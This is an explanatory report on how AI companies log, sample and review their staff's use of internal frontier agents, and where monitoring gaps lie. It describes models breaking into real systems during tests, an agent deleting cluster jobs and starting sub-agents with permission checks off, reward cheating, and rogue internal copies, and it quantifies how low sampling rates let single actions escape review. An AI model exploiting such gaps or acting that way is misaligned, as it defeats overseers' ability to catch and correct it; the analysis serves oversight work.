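# Employees' Use of Frontier AI Models Outside Their Company's Monitored Systems

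## How AI companies use and watch their own models

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models sell access to them and also use them in-house for research, engineering and day-to-day operations, often including models that customers can't buy yet. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, say publicly that they log and review what the models do for staff and limit it with permissions. They cite these safeguards as a reason to think that a misbehaving model could do little lasting damage. But an employee can usually reach a model in more than one way, and a personal script or a job on a research cluster may lack some or all of the safeguards in the company's standard tools.

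### What employees do with the models

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The system is past development by then, and the company's own staff use it for real tasks. At Anthropic, those tasks include writing code, generating data, training new models and maintaining the safeguards on released ones. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code.

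Agents do much of this work. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools that let it execute commands, edit files and start other programs. It runs a command, reads the output and goes on to the next command, whereas a chatbot only suggests commands. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that staff often gave the model tasks lasting hours or days, in some settings with little human contact during the task.

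An agent needs an account to act through, and the most convenient one is the account of the employee who started it. A program that an engineer launches from a terminal inherits the engineer's permissions there. An agent with a weaker account would stall whenever a job required access that only the engineer had. These permissions also make the agent powerful. Kwon and Casper write that an internal system may read proprietary code, write to experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems, which no company lets a customer's chatbot do. Developers also often run "helpful-only" versions of the model, which comply with any request, because the users are known employees and refusals get in the way of research.

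Anthropic did not give Mythos Preview permission to manage access controls. Anthropic still concluded that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that worried the company, and that restricted access alone could not rule out any of them.

AI companies sometimes use models internally that the public cannot use. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview to its own staff first, then to a small group of customers, without a general release. Its August 2026 risk report covered another model, called "Model 2", which thezvi describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and reserved for internal use. Anthropic learns about problems with its models partly from customers, who complain, post about odd behaviour and press the thumbs-down button. A model without customers generates no such reports, so the company can learn about its behaviour only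 through its own monitoring.

### The path of one request

When an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a nightly data job has started failing and fix it, the request goes first to a harness, also called a scaffold. This is the program that sends prompts to the model, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is a harness, but a forty-line script can be one too. The harness adds standing instructions, text from relevant files and a list of available tools, such as one for running shell commands. It then sends everything to the inference service, the company's servers that run the model and answer requests from harnesses and scripts. Each request includes a key or login that identifies the sender.

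The model then produces text, which may include reasoning, a message to the engineer, and a tool call. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to print the last hundred lines of the job's error log. The inference service returns the text to the harness, and the command runs on the engineer's machine only if the harness executes it. It runs with the permissions of the account in use. The harness then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the inference service. A repair can take dozens of these rounds, and the engineer may watch all of them or none.

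A company can record or stop the action at each step. A sandbox is an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks, and a classifier is a model or program that sorts text or actions into acceptable and unacceptable.

| Point on the path | What a record can hold | What can stop the action |
|---|---|---|
| Employee gives the harness a task | The instruction, the settings, the tools switched on | Settings that withhold a tool or confine the agent to a sandbox |
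| Harness calls the inference service | The full prompt and the key that sent it | Refusal of requests from unapproved keys or programs |
| Model produces output | Reasoning, replies, proposed tool calls | A classifier that withholds or cuts off the output |
| Harness handles the tool call | The exact command, and who or what approved it | A rule, a person or a classifier that refuses the command |
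| Command takes effect on a machine | Programs started, files changed, network connections | Account permissions, network blocks, the walls of a sandbox |
| Finished code goes to the shared codebase | The proposed change and its reviews | A reviewer who rejects the change |

No single row is a complete record of what happened. A record at the inference service contains the proposed command, and also the result if the harness sends it back. It contains only text, so it does not show what a command did to files that nobody printed. Records on the machine show that a process under the engineer's name deleted a folder, but they may not show whether the engineer or an agent caused the deletion, or why.

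Agents that start other agents make monitoring harder, because each new agent has its own path and harness settings. Kwon and Casper argue that once an AI system can invoke other systems, modify the code they depend on and launch training runs, no single checkpoint captures the combined risk.

### Four safeguards and one deleted folder

Suppose the agent finds that the nightly job fails because a shared disk is full, and it proposes a command to delete a folder of old results. The folder belongs to a colleague who still needs it. This is the sort of honest mistake a hurried person makes, so it is a fair test of what the safeguards do.

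A permission check compares an action with a rule about who may do what. The machine's rule lets the engineer's account delete the folder, so it lets the agent delete it too. The harness can apply a stricter rule. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code usually shows the employee any shell command that is not on that employee's list of allowed commands and waits for approval. If the list included the command for running tests but not the one for deleting the folder, the agent could run the tests without asking but would need approval for the deletion.

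The engineer may not catch the mistake. Anthropic judged this human review to be weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the request. It suspected that people grow careless because nearly everything they review is harmless. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. In its pilot risk report for the summer of 2025, Anthropic (2025) said that some did so while holding elevated permissions of the kind that require a second person's consent.

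A blocking control is any check that can stop an action before it happens. A simple example is a prompt that asks a human to approve the action. A classifier can replace the human, assessing each command in context and refusing those that look dangerous or go beyond the task. A good classifier might detect that a command involves someone else's folder. Anthropic uses either a sandbox or this kind of classifier for its most autonomous internal agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a newer classifier for the company's test environments, built after models under evaluation broke into real computer systems. When a model aggressively probes the environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

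Blocking is the only safeguard that would have saved the folder outright, but it is also the hardest to get right because every false alarm stops someone's work. It can also fail. In April 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two barriers, the sandbox or the classifier, and it had not tested either against the catastrophic scenarios in its risk assessment.

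Logging means keeping a record of prompts, outputs and actions, whether or not anyone examines it. A log doesn't prevent the deletion, but when the colleague asks where the results went, the team can use it to find the command, the agent that issued it and the reasoning behind it. Plenty of recorded activity stays unread. According to Anthropic's April account, the company logged most of its model evaluation runs, but its automated review did not cover most of them. Investigators could still consult the logs afterwards, provided that nobody had tampered with them.

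In offline monitoring, another model and then people review recorded activity after the actions have taken place. In April 2026, Anthropic's system used two monitors built on Claude Opus 4.6 to check samples of internal traffic, one using only the model's output and the other using the prompts as well. A further stage discarded common false alarms and summarized the rest, and researchers read about 50 agent sessions a week themselves. If they found something alarming, staff could reverse the damage, search for similar cases, patch the tools or change how the company trains its models.

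A flag the morning after the folder is lost is of some use if a backup exists, but of very little use otherwise. Anthropic makes the same point about more serious cases, saying that after-the-fact monitoring is unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo. A flag may also never reach a person. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster by mistake. The monitors flagged both exchanges, but the filtering stage passed neither on to the researchers, probably because it prioritized more dangerous conduct.

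Offline monitoring requires a log, which exists only if the activity passes through a system that records it. Blocking can work without a log, but only on routes where someone has installed it.

### Risk reports and the safeguards they list

A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose with its safeguards in place. Anthropic publishes these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing the most severe risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires each report to explain how the models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the measures against that harm relate to one another. The report must also assess the overall risk and give the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify it. Anthropic puts the reports online with some passages redacted and aims to have outside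 experts review them.

The parts about misbehaving models cover harm that starts with the model, such as corrupting safety research or planting a hidden weakness in code. They don't cover people who deliberately misuse a model. In April 2026 Anthropic split its assessment into the chance that the model would attempt such harm and the chance that the attempt would succeed. The safeguards on internal use mainly affect the chance of success.

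Four of the safeguards in the February 2026 report on Opus 4.6 matter most for employees' use. The first in Anthropic's list is informal observation. Staff work with the models all day and report surprising behaviour through feedback buttons and internal chat channels, most readily in the first days after a new model arrives. This takes little effort and catches things that nobody thought to look for, but it works only where a person is paying attention. The next safeguard is automated review of coding-agent use, which applies offline monitoring to Claude Code, the tool through which Anthropic's models most often take consequential actions inside the company. A small minority of employees had opted out of this review, for example because they handled user data that the monitor could not yet protect adequately.

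Code review happens later. People read changes before they enter the shared codebases, a Claude model checks for security holes and for mismatches between a change's description and what it does, and automatic tests check that new infrastructure code keeps certain security rules intact. Review covers most of the important code for building and running models, but only some research code. No reviewer would have seen the folder's deletion, because it involved no change to shared code. Security monitoring covers the company's servers and staff devices. It depends least on how an employee called the model, because it records what happens on the machine. But Anthropic designed it to catch outside attackers and malicious insiders, and an agent doing ordinary work under an engineer's login may look much like the engineer.

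Automated review is the newest of the four. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented its assessment as practice for later obligations, and the review it relied on was at a "pilot stage" and covered only Claude Code. The report also identified a weak spot in experimental agents, which Anthropic expected in many cases to have more power and less monitoring than the standard tools. By February 2026 the company no longer called the review a pilot. By April the review covered small samples of other internal traffic, and a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in it. At the end of August Anthropic announced that it had extended the review to most other internal use of frontier agents. It was also building controls on internal inference to keep employees from accidentally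 running agents with weaker protections. The policy in force since July sets a broader goal of "eyes on everything", meaning that all critical AI development work is logged centrally and AI searches the logs for problems.

Each of the four safeguards covers one place where the model is used: a person's screen, a coding tool, a shared codebase or a server. None of them applies when the model is used elsewhere. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that document, one employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company discovered the problem only because a large number of jobs had vanished, and its monitoring system had no record of the agent's actions. The incident raises the question of how much such a system should count towards the claim that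 the risk is low when it does not cover all of the staff's AI use.

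## What makes a use of a model unmonitored

Staff who work outside the standard coding tool still have some safeguards. When an engineer's own script calls a model, the inference service usually still receives the request and can keep a copy, but the engineer no longer gets a prompt to approve risky commands. "Unmonitored" therefore needs a more exact definition than "not in the approved tool".

A surface is a distinct route by which someone can run a model, such as the standard coding tool, a raw API key or a cluster job. Five questions describe what a company can see and control on a surface:

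1. Does anything record what the model does?
2. Does anyone, or any program, review the record?
3. Does anything check the model's actions against permissions?
4. Can the company trace the activity to a person?
5. Can the company stop the activity centrally, without help from whoever started it?

A surface is unmonitored if nothing records the model's activity there, or if a record exists but has no meaningful chance of being reviewed. Permissions, tracing and central stopping affect how much damage an agent can do and how fast the company can respond, but they don't make a surface monitored. A model in a sealed sandbox with no log is unmonitored, though probably harmless. Even a monitored agent with a complete, closely read log could do a lot of damage before anyone reads the log if it has an administrator's account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,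 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and it makes the same distinction by listing agents' monitoring and permissions as separate things to inspect.

### What each question asks for

A full record includes the prompts, outputs and actions, and where the company keeps it also matters. If a script saves its transcripts only to a folder on an engineer's laptop, reviewers won't know they exist, and an agent working on that laptop could delete them by accident.

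Much activity is logged but not reviewed. In August 2026 Anthropic left some non-coding use out of its offline monitoring but logged most of it, according to passages that thezvi quotes from the company's risk report. Nothing would prompt investigators to look at those logs before an accident.

An agent is always bound by the limits of the account it uses, so the useful question is whether any check restricts it more than the employee's own account does. That account may have broad access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's engineers would once have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was routine twelve months later.

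Actions are difficult to trace to a person when a program has its own login. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, describes service accounts as having "no human identity attached". That is sensible for a program with one narrow job, such as sorting support tickets. But if a researcher's experimental agent runs under a service account, the log may show only that the account deleted a folder, and someone then has to find out who started the agent and what it was supposed to do.

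The inference service is the natural place to stop agents centrally, because an agent can take no new steps once the service refuses its calls. Any programs the agent has already started will keep running, though. The same guide cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider, and Anthropic comments that even a response that takes days is too slow for agents.

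### Four routes outside the standard tools

The routes overlap, since a script needs a key and a cluster job may consist of a script. But employees use them for different work, and the routes tend to lack different safeguards.

**A personal script** suits repetitive work. Suppose an engineer wants to sort 5,000 bug reports by likely cause. Pasting them into a chat window would take days, but a short script can send each report to the model and put the answers in a spreadsheet. Little can go wrong while the model only returns text. The risk grows if the engineer adds a line that runs whatever command the model suggests. The script is then a harness, and it has no approval prompt unless the engineer wrote one. The inference service still receives every call under the engineer's key, so the calls are usually still recorded and traceable to a person. Review is less likely, because companies mainly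 monitor the coding tools that most staff use.

**A research-cluster job** runs on a large group of shared computers. A researcher might want 2,000 copies of an agent to attempt the same test overnight, or might need a model to generate training data for another model. Nobody is awake to approve commands, so the researcher has a strong reason to turn off the approval prompts. The job may run under a shared account or a service account, which makes it harder to trace to a person. If it loads its own copy of the model instead of calling the inference service, there is no central record either. Operators can kill a job, but only if they can tell which of several thousand is causing the problem. A cluster job can lack all five properties, and it can also put an agent close to the company's most valuable machines.

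**A raw API key** is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove that it may use the model. With a key, a researcher can see how a model behaves without the standing instructions that a tool like Claude Code adds, or connect the model to a database. The key controls access to the model but doesn't limit what the program does with the reply. If six people share a key, the log shows all their requests as coming from one sender. Revoking the key is quick, but it breaks everything else that depends on the key, so a cautious operator might hesitate.

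**A local harness** is an agent program that an employee runs in place of the standard one. It might be an open-source tool, a text editor add-on or a program the employee wrote to improve on the standard harness. Designing harnesses is part of an AI company's business, so some employees have to run versions that the company hasn't yet approved. A local harness doesn't use the standard harness's list of allowed commands, approval prompts or classifier, and it may have good equivalents or none. Its calls to the model still reach the inference service, as calls from a personal script do.

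The table gives the typical case for each route, based on the architecture rather than on any company's account of its own systems. A particular company may have closed any of these gaps.

| Route | Central record | Review | Checks stricter than the employee's account | Link to a person | Central stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal script | Usually, at the inference service | Rare | Only what the author wrote | Usually, through the key | Yes, by revoking the key |
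| Research-cluster job | Only if its calls go to the inference service | Rare | Few, as nobody is present to approve commands | Doubtful under a shared or service account | Yes, once operators identify the job |
| Raw API key | Usually | Varies with the kind of traffic | None from the key itself | Only if one person holds the key | Yes, but it breaks other work on the same key |
| Local harness | Model calls usually, effects on the machine often not | Less than for the standard tool | Whatever the harness includes | Usually | Model calls yes, programs already running no |

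### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

Nearly all the published evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. The research centre GovAI wrote in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that, as far as it knew, only these two companies had published anything about their offline monitoring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has the most direct statement about scripts and local harnesses. It said that employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments "without further supervision", usually with restricted tool permissions. It also said that staff were increasingly running autonomous agents built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for making agents, and that only some of these ran in sandboxes. OpenAI has similarly said that the small part of its internal coding traffic that its monitors did not cover came mainly from bespoke or local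 setups.

In the August passages that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic said its offline monitoring still missed some employees and some use on clusters with very sensitive resources.

An employee who calls a model with a raw API key may still be monitored. The table of monitoring rates that ai.rud.is took from the August report has a row for internal API traffic outside the common coding agents. Anthropic sampled this traffic at a far lower rate than the agents' traffic, but the row shows that at least some calls from keys and scripts reached the monitors.

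OpenAI makes a broader claim in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which says that the company monitors "all internal deployments that use tools". OpenAI uses "internal deployment" to mean employees' practical work with models, as distinct from research, in which staff train, test and use models in sandboxes. A cluster job that tests a new harness on a real codebase could plausibly count as either, so the claim may not cover it. The job may still be monitored, because OpenAI says that it monitors models during research too.

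None of these statements gives the number of keys, scripts or unapproved harnesses in use. There is good evidence that these routes exist and have weaker safeguards, but how much they are used is mostly unknown.

### Failures that have other causes

On an unmonitored surface, a monitor has no transcripts to read, so replacing it with a better model doesn't help. This differs from a monitor reading a transcript and missing the problem. In a pilot test that Anthropic reported in February, its automated reviewer caught 91% of 187 synthetic transcripts that contained subtle attacks. It misjudged the other 9%, but a better model could search the same logs later and find what it missed.

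A monitor may also raise a flag that nobody reads. In February, Anthropic's reviewer raised about 10,000 flags a week. After automatic filtering, a researcher read summaries of what was left and about 20 full transcripts. GovAI points out that such filters can discard transcripts that the monitor was right to flag. According to thezvi's account of the August report, the filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the correct flags. Charnock and colleagues propose that inspections check separately whether monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they flag harm reliably, and whether staff review and escalate the flags. Only the check on coverage concerns unmonitored surfaces.

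An intruder with a stolen key poses a different problem from an employee working outside monitored systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* describes how members of a private Discord channel used a contractor's credentials to reach Claude Mythos and built simple websites with it. ai.rud.is summarises, from Anthropic's side, what may be the same episode, in which contractors at data-labelling vendors got hold of an API key in April 2026 and could reach models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. Security teams look for intruders by watching for unexpected activity, such as a login from an unknown device. An employee doing ordinary work with a legitimate key produces no such sign, and the company has no reason to cut them off.

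The last case to exclude is a copy of a model that the model itself has started. Anthropic calls this a "persistent rogue internal deployment" and includes it among eight pathways by which a misbehaving model could contribute to catastrophe. It differs from work on an unmonitored surface because no employee asked for it. The two are connected, because a rogue copy would be easiest to hide where nobody keeps logs. Some cases are also hard to classify. An engineer who tells an agent to start twenty helpers has authorised them, even without knowing how the agent will configure them. Helpers that the agent starts when the task didn't call for them are less clearly authorised.

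### Hard cases

If a company logs a script's calls but almost never samples them, the script can be monitored for repeated misconduct but unmonitored for a single irreversible act. In August, Anthropic's monitor that reads both prompts and outputs sampled 0.2% of tool-using API traffic outside the common coding agents, according to ai.rud.is. If this were the only check and it picked calls independently, a task of 30 calls would escape review entirely about 94% of the time, while a script that made 10,000 calls a night would almost certainly have some of them reviewed. Sampling at this rate could reveal a habit, such as a model regularly lying about its results, but it would probably miss a single bad deletion. A "meaningful chance of review" therefore has no fixed threshold, because the chance depends on how many calls the monitor can sample from before the harm is done.

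When an exempt employee uses the approved tool, the harness still prompts for approval before risky commands, and the company knows who is using the tool and can cut off the account. But no monitor reviews the sessions, so the use is unmonitored. In February the automated review covered more than 90% of Anthropic's employees. The tool may still log an exempt employee's sessions, in which case investigators can use the transcripts to reconstruct an accident. They could not do so for the unlogged employee whose agent deleted the cluster jobs. Two engineers can run identical copies of Claude Code, one monitored and the other not, so a surface has to include the person and the settings as well as the program.

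The five questions need separate answers for each sub-agent. When a monitored agent starts a sub-agent, the parent's log contains the command that started it and whatever it sends back. The sub-agent's own work is recorded only if the sub-agent also runs through a system that keeps records. The deleted cluster jobs are only a partial example, because the main agent was unmonitored too. Old instructions caused it to start its sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and no monitor covered them. The episode shows that a sub-agent can run with settings that nobody has looked at for some time.

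The hardest case is a researcher who loads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, directly on a cluster. The researcher's program runs the model itself, so no call reaches the inference service and none of that service's safeguards apply. Only the security around the weights remains. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to them and lets only approved company devices log in to the systems that hold them. It has since reduced the number of accounts with standing access to those systems and expanded its monitoring of what happens on individual machines. These controls can show who opened the weights and how long a process then ran, but not what the model wrote or why it ran a given command. Such use is unmonitored unless the job itself sends its transcripts to a central store that someone reviews. It may still be fully traceable, and a sandbox may make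 it quite safe. Training routinely works this way, since a model in training has to produce text on the cluster. OpenAI says it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring at that stage because it knows less about the model's alignment.

### Why staff keep working outside the standard tools

Experiments often need settings that the standard tools don't offer. Kwon and Casper write that customers reach a model through defined interfaces that meter and log their use, while employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its behavioural guidelines or connect it to different tools. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that the people who work with "helpful-only" versions often include researchers who evaluate models.

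In a recent experiment with an unusual setup, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. Researchers then placed the model in simulated security incidents where a second model invented the result of every tool call. Ordinary coding tools aren't built for this. A monitor designed for ordinary work would also do badly here, since it would flag the misconduct that the researchers were trying to provoke. That is a stronger reason to give such experiments a different monitor than to give them none.

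New tools and new uses also arrive faster than companies can attach monitors to them. Anthropic has said that by April 2026 its staff relied on autonomous agents so heavily that its older ways of controlling access and watching activity no longer fitted. In February it had described the safeguards on its most common autonomous coding agents as "evolving rapidly". According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months. Kwon and Casper suggest that monitors lag because internal systems change continuously and, unlike products, have no release date to give the company a natural moment to check that safeguards are in place. An engineer's experiment can become something the whole team relies on without ever reaching such a moment.

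Anthropic let some employees who handled user data opt out of its automated review because their work was confidential. Offline monitoring copies a session to another model and sometimes to a researcher, and a company that has promised to limit who sees its customers' data can't do this freely. But the opt-out also removes review from work that involves sensitive data.

Developers rarely state these reasons directly. The privacy exemption is the only case here in which a developer explains why particular employees fall outside its monitoring. Anthropic's remarks about pace concern its access and monitoring in general, and the evidence about unusual settings comes from outsiders' descriptions of how researchers work. Neither company has said how often staff choose an unmonitored route because it is faster or because approval prompts annoy them, though both motives seem likely.

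Some staff may use a model outside monitored systems without choosing to. An engineer may copy a colleague's working script, including its key and settings, without realizing that it lacks safeguards, because the script runs just as well without them. The controls on internal inference that Anthropic announced in August are meant to prevent such accidents.

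## What a monitoring percentage measures

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In April, Anthropic published monitoring rates for its staff's use, the lowest of which was 0.02%. The two companies counted different things, so nobody can rank them on these figures. Coverage is the share of activity that reaches a monitor, and the same day's work can have 99% coverage by one count and 33% by another.

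### The published figures

OpenAI's 99.9% figure excludes anything staff do with the models other than coding. The monitor, which was GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, received the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and everything it had read. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% comes from bespoke and local setups, which probably don't send their transcripts anywhere the monitor can reach. Cost is a less likely obstacle, because monitoring the rest would add only about a thousandth to the computing bill.

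Anthropic's February figures count the code edits and shell commands that Claude Code wrote. For more than 90% of employees, Anthropic ran a monitoring model on at least 10% of these actions. The share examined was higher, because the monitor also looked at earlier actions in the session. In its broader risk report that month, Anthropic also said that automated monitoring covered "a large majority" of internal Claude Code use. Both descriptions fit a monitor that was active for nearly all employees but may have run on only a tenth of their agents' actions.

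By April Anthropic's output-only monitor and its fuller one, which also reads prompts, had separate rates. Some of the rates depend on extended thinking, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Anthropic gave these figures:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended thinking, from the most common harnesses | Output only | All |
| Other outputs with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
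| Calls in which the model takes an action, from the most common harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic, on top of the rates above | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

The table that ai.rud.is took from the August risk report has the same five rates, with a note that Anthropic applied the lowest one inconsistently. According to thezvi, that report covers events up to 15 July 2026. Anthropic has since widened its monitoring, so the rates describe the system at that time.

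"All" in the top row means all outputs produced with extended thinking for most internal users. A monitor that reads only outputs has access to a command to delete a folder, but not to the engineer's request for it unless the model mentions that request. None of the rates cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or most evaluations. Reinforcement learning has separate monitors. Anthropic said in April that the system in the table covered only a minority of agent activity inside sandboxes.

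The lower rates, 25% and 0.2%, are minimums for the share of calls the fuller monitor reads. It also reads every call the output-only monitor flags, whatever the sampling rate.

All these percentages come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers GovAI knew had published anything about offline monitoring. If GovAI is right, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published no figures. They may still do such monitoring, and companies may also share information about it privately. Google and Meta, but not xAI, joined Anthropic and OpenAI in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from agents that developers use internally.

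### Employees, sessions, calls or tokens

Suppose a company has 100 employees. Ninety-eight of them use the standard coding tool, where a monitor reads everything. Each runs ten sessions a day, and each session makes 50 calls to the model. The other two employees run their own harnesses on a cluster, out of the monitor's reach. Each starts five long sessions a day, and each session makes 2,000 calls. An ordinary call contains 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and a cluster call contains 100,000. All these numbers are invented, but they give very different answers to the question of how much the company monitors:

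| What the company counts | Monitored | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 98 | 100 | 98% |
| Sessions | 980 | 990 | 99% |
| Calls | 49,000 | 69,000 | 71% |
| Tokens | 0.98 billion | 2.98 billion | 33% |

Counting employees helps find people with exemptions, but it counts someone who asks one question a day the same as someone who runs agents all night. Counting sessions has a similar flaw, since a two-minute query counts as much as a week-long job. The number of calls is closer to the number of times an agent could have acted. Token counts track the amount of computing used, and they weight long sessions heavily because the harness usually resends the whole conversation with every call.

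Anthropic's February figure, that more than 90% of employees have at least 10% of their agents' edits and commands read, combines two of these counts. If the exempt employees use Claude Code about as much as their colleagues do, the company reads at least 9% of all edits and commands (90% × 10%). If the exempt tenth did half of the work, the minimum would be 5%.

The percentage also depends on which traffic is counted. If the invented company reported coverage of "coding traffic" and classed the cluster jobs as research, its figure would be 100% on every row.

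The company could also report 100% without choosing a flattering category. If the two researchers' jobs load their own copies of the model, the inference service never receives their calls. The company's records then show 49,000 calls, all of them monitored, and whoever compiles the figure has no reason to doubt it. If monitors cover a share r of recorded activity, and a share u of all activity goes unrecorded, the true coverage is r × (1 − u). With 5% of activity unrecorded, 99.9% becomes about 95%. But the company can't calculate u from its logs, because they don't include the unrecorded activity. At Anthropic, a coverage figure based on the logs would have left the unlogged session that deleted the cluster jobs out of both the monitored traffic and the total.

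OpenAI gave a size for its monitoring gap, which suggests that it could at least count the traffic there. Perhaps the inference service received those calls but the monitor never got the transcripts. A model that runs directly from its weights on a cluster makes no calls to that service, so the 99.9% figure doesn't show whether OpenAI has many models running this way or none.

### What a sampling rate catches

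Suppose a monitor picks each call independently with probability p. A given call escapes with probability 1 − p, and all n calls in a session escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the monitor reads at least one call in the session is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Sampling rate | Chance of reading one given call | Chance of reading at least one call out of 200 | Calls needed for a 95% chance of reading at least one |
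|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | Over 99.99% | 11 |
| 5% | 5% | Over 99.99% | 59 |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 33% | About 1,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 4% | About 15,000 |

If an agent does one terrible thing in one call, and the monitor reads each sampled call on its own, the monitor has a 0.2% chance of reading that call, even if there is a 33% chance that somebody looks at some part of the session.

For Anthropic's other API traffic, the monitor that reads prompts samples 0.2% of calls. If a script's model uses extended thinking and tools, each call also has a 5% chance of reaching the output-only monitor, and a flag there triggers the fuller reading. Agents that use tools without extended thinking therefore have the weakest coverage, with about a 0.2% chance that a monitor picks any particular call.

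The conversation history improves these odds because the harness resends it, so a monitor that reads the prompt of call 150 can also see what the agent did at call 40. An action at call k of n therefore has n − k + 1 chances to be seen, and the probability that it is seen at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^(n − k + 1). At a 25% rate, ten later eligible calls raise the chance from 25% to 96%. At 0.2%, an action at call 10 of 200 has a 32% chance, the average over all 200 positions is about 18%, and the chance for an action in the last call stays at 0.2%.

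Anthropic relied on this effect in April, when it said that the fuller monitor covered most prompts from the common harnesses because most sessions contain many actions. ai.rud.is reports a different measure for August, when roughly half of the tokens from agent harnesses reached that monitor at some point. One possible reason this is lower than the 96% above is that the 25% rate applies only to calls in which the model takes an action, and a short session may contain few of those.

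The history is sometimes incomplete, because some harnesses cut or summarise old material to save space, and a sub-agent's own steps don't appear in its parent's conversation. A monitor may also miss something that is in the history. On a benchmark of 20 hard transcripts, the fuller monitor caught 87% when the transcripts were presented alone and 32% when they were embedded in very long ones. Anthropic considers the long version less like its own practice, since it runs the monitor many times during a session. On an internal test set, the monitor still caught 87% after 400,000 tokens of harmless text. It seems fair to count an action as covered if it reaches a monitor only as old history, but as less well covered than one the monitor reads when it happens.

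A monitor that samples whole sessions at 0.2% has a 0.2% chance of reviewing a given 200-call session, compared with a 33% chance of reading at least one of its calls if the monitor samples individual calls at the same rate. Both methods read an average of 0.4 calls per session, not counting the conversation history resent with each call. Sampling calls is much better at finding conduct that recurs. If 50 of the 200 calls contain a lie about test results, sampling calls gives a 9.5% chance of reading at least one of them, while sampling sessions still gives 0.2%. Sampling sessions is better when no single step looks wrong and the problem shows only in the sequence. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether it samples calls independently, so these percentages illustrate the rates and don't estimate how well its system performs.

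Anthropic argues that sampling may be enough because it expects that a model that tried something seriously harmful would usually try more than once, giving monitors several chances to catch it. A footnote to the April report supports this with a calculation, which assumes that the model attacks independently at each of n good opportunities, at the rate that makes exactly one attack most likely. That rate is 1/n, and for large n it gives about a 37% chance of exactly one attack and about a 63% chance of either none or at least two.

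The calculation is right, but it gives less support than it seems to. More than half of that 63% is the chance that the model never attacks. Among the cases with at least one attack, 58% have exactly one, and a model with a lower attack rate would be even more likely to stop at one. A second attack also does little to improve detection when few calls are sampled. The chance of sampling at least one of two given calls is 44% at a 25% sampling rate but 0.4% at a 0.2% rate. Repeated attacks are a good reason to trust the monitoring of the common coding tools. For other API traffic, detection would take hundreds of attempts, or help from the history or the output-only monitor.

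### Weighting sessions by possible harm

So far every session has counted the same, whether it sorts bug reports or can delete other people's cluster jobs. Risk-weighted coverage drops that assumption. Give each session a weight, w, for how much harm it could do, and a coverage, c, which is 1 if a monitor reads the session and 0 if none does. If the monitor samples, c is the chance that it sees what matters. Then:

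risk-weighted coverage = (sum of w × c) ÷ (sum of w)

Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 sessions and its monitors miss 1,000 of them. Ordinary coverage is 99.9%. Now suppose each missed session carries 500 times the risk weight of a monitored one. The monitored sessions have a total weight of 999,000 and the missed ones 500,000, so risk-weighted coverage is 999,000 ÷ 1,499,000, or about 67%.

The weight of 500 is invented. A session could reach it by running ten times as long as usual, with ten times the access and a fifth of the supervision, if it makes sense to multiply these factors. A weight of 10 would give risk-weighted coverage of 99.0%, and a weight of 100 would give 90.9%. If the missed sessions all ran in sealed sandboxes and carried only a tenth of the ordinary weight, coverage would be 99.99%, slightly above the headline figure.

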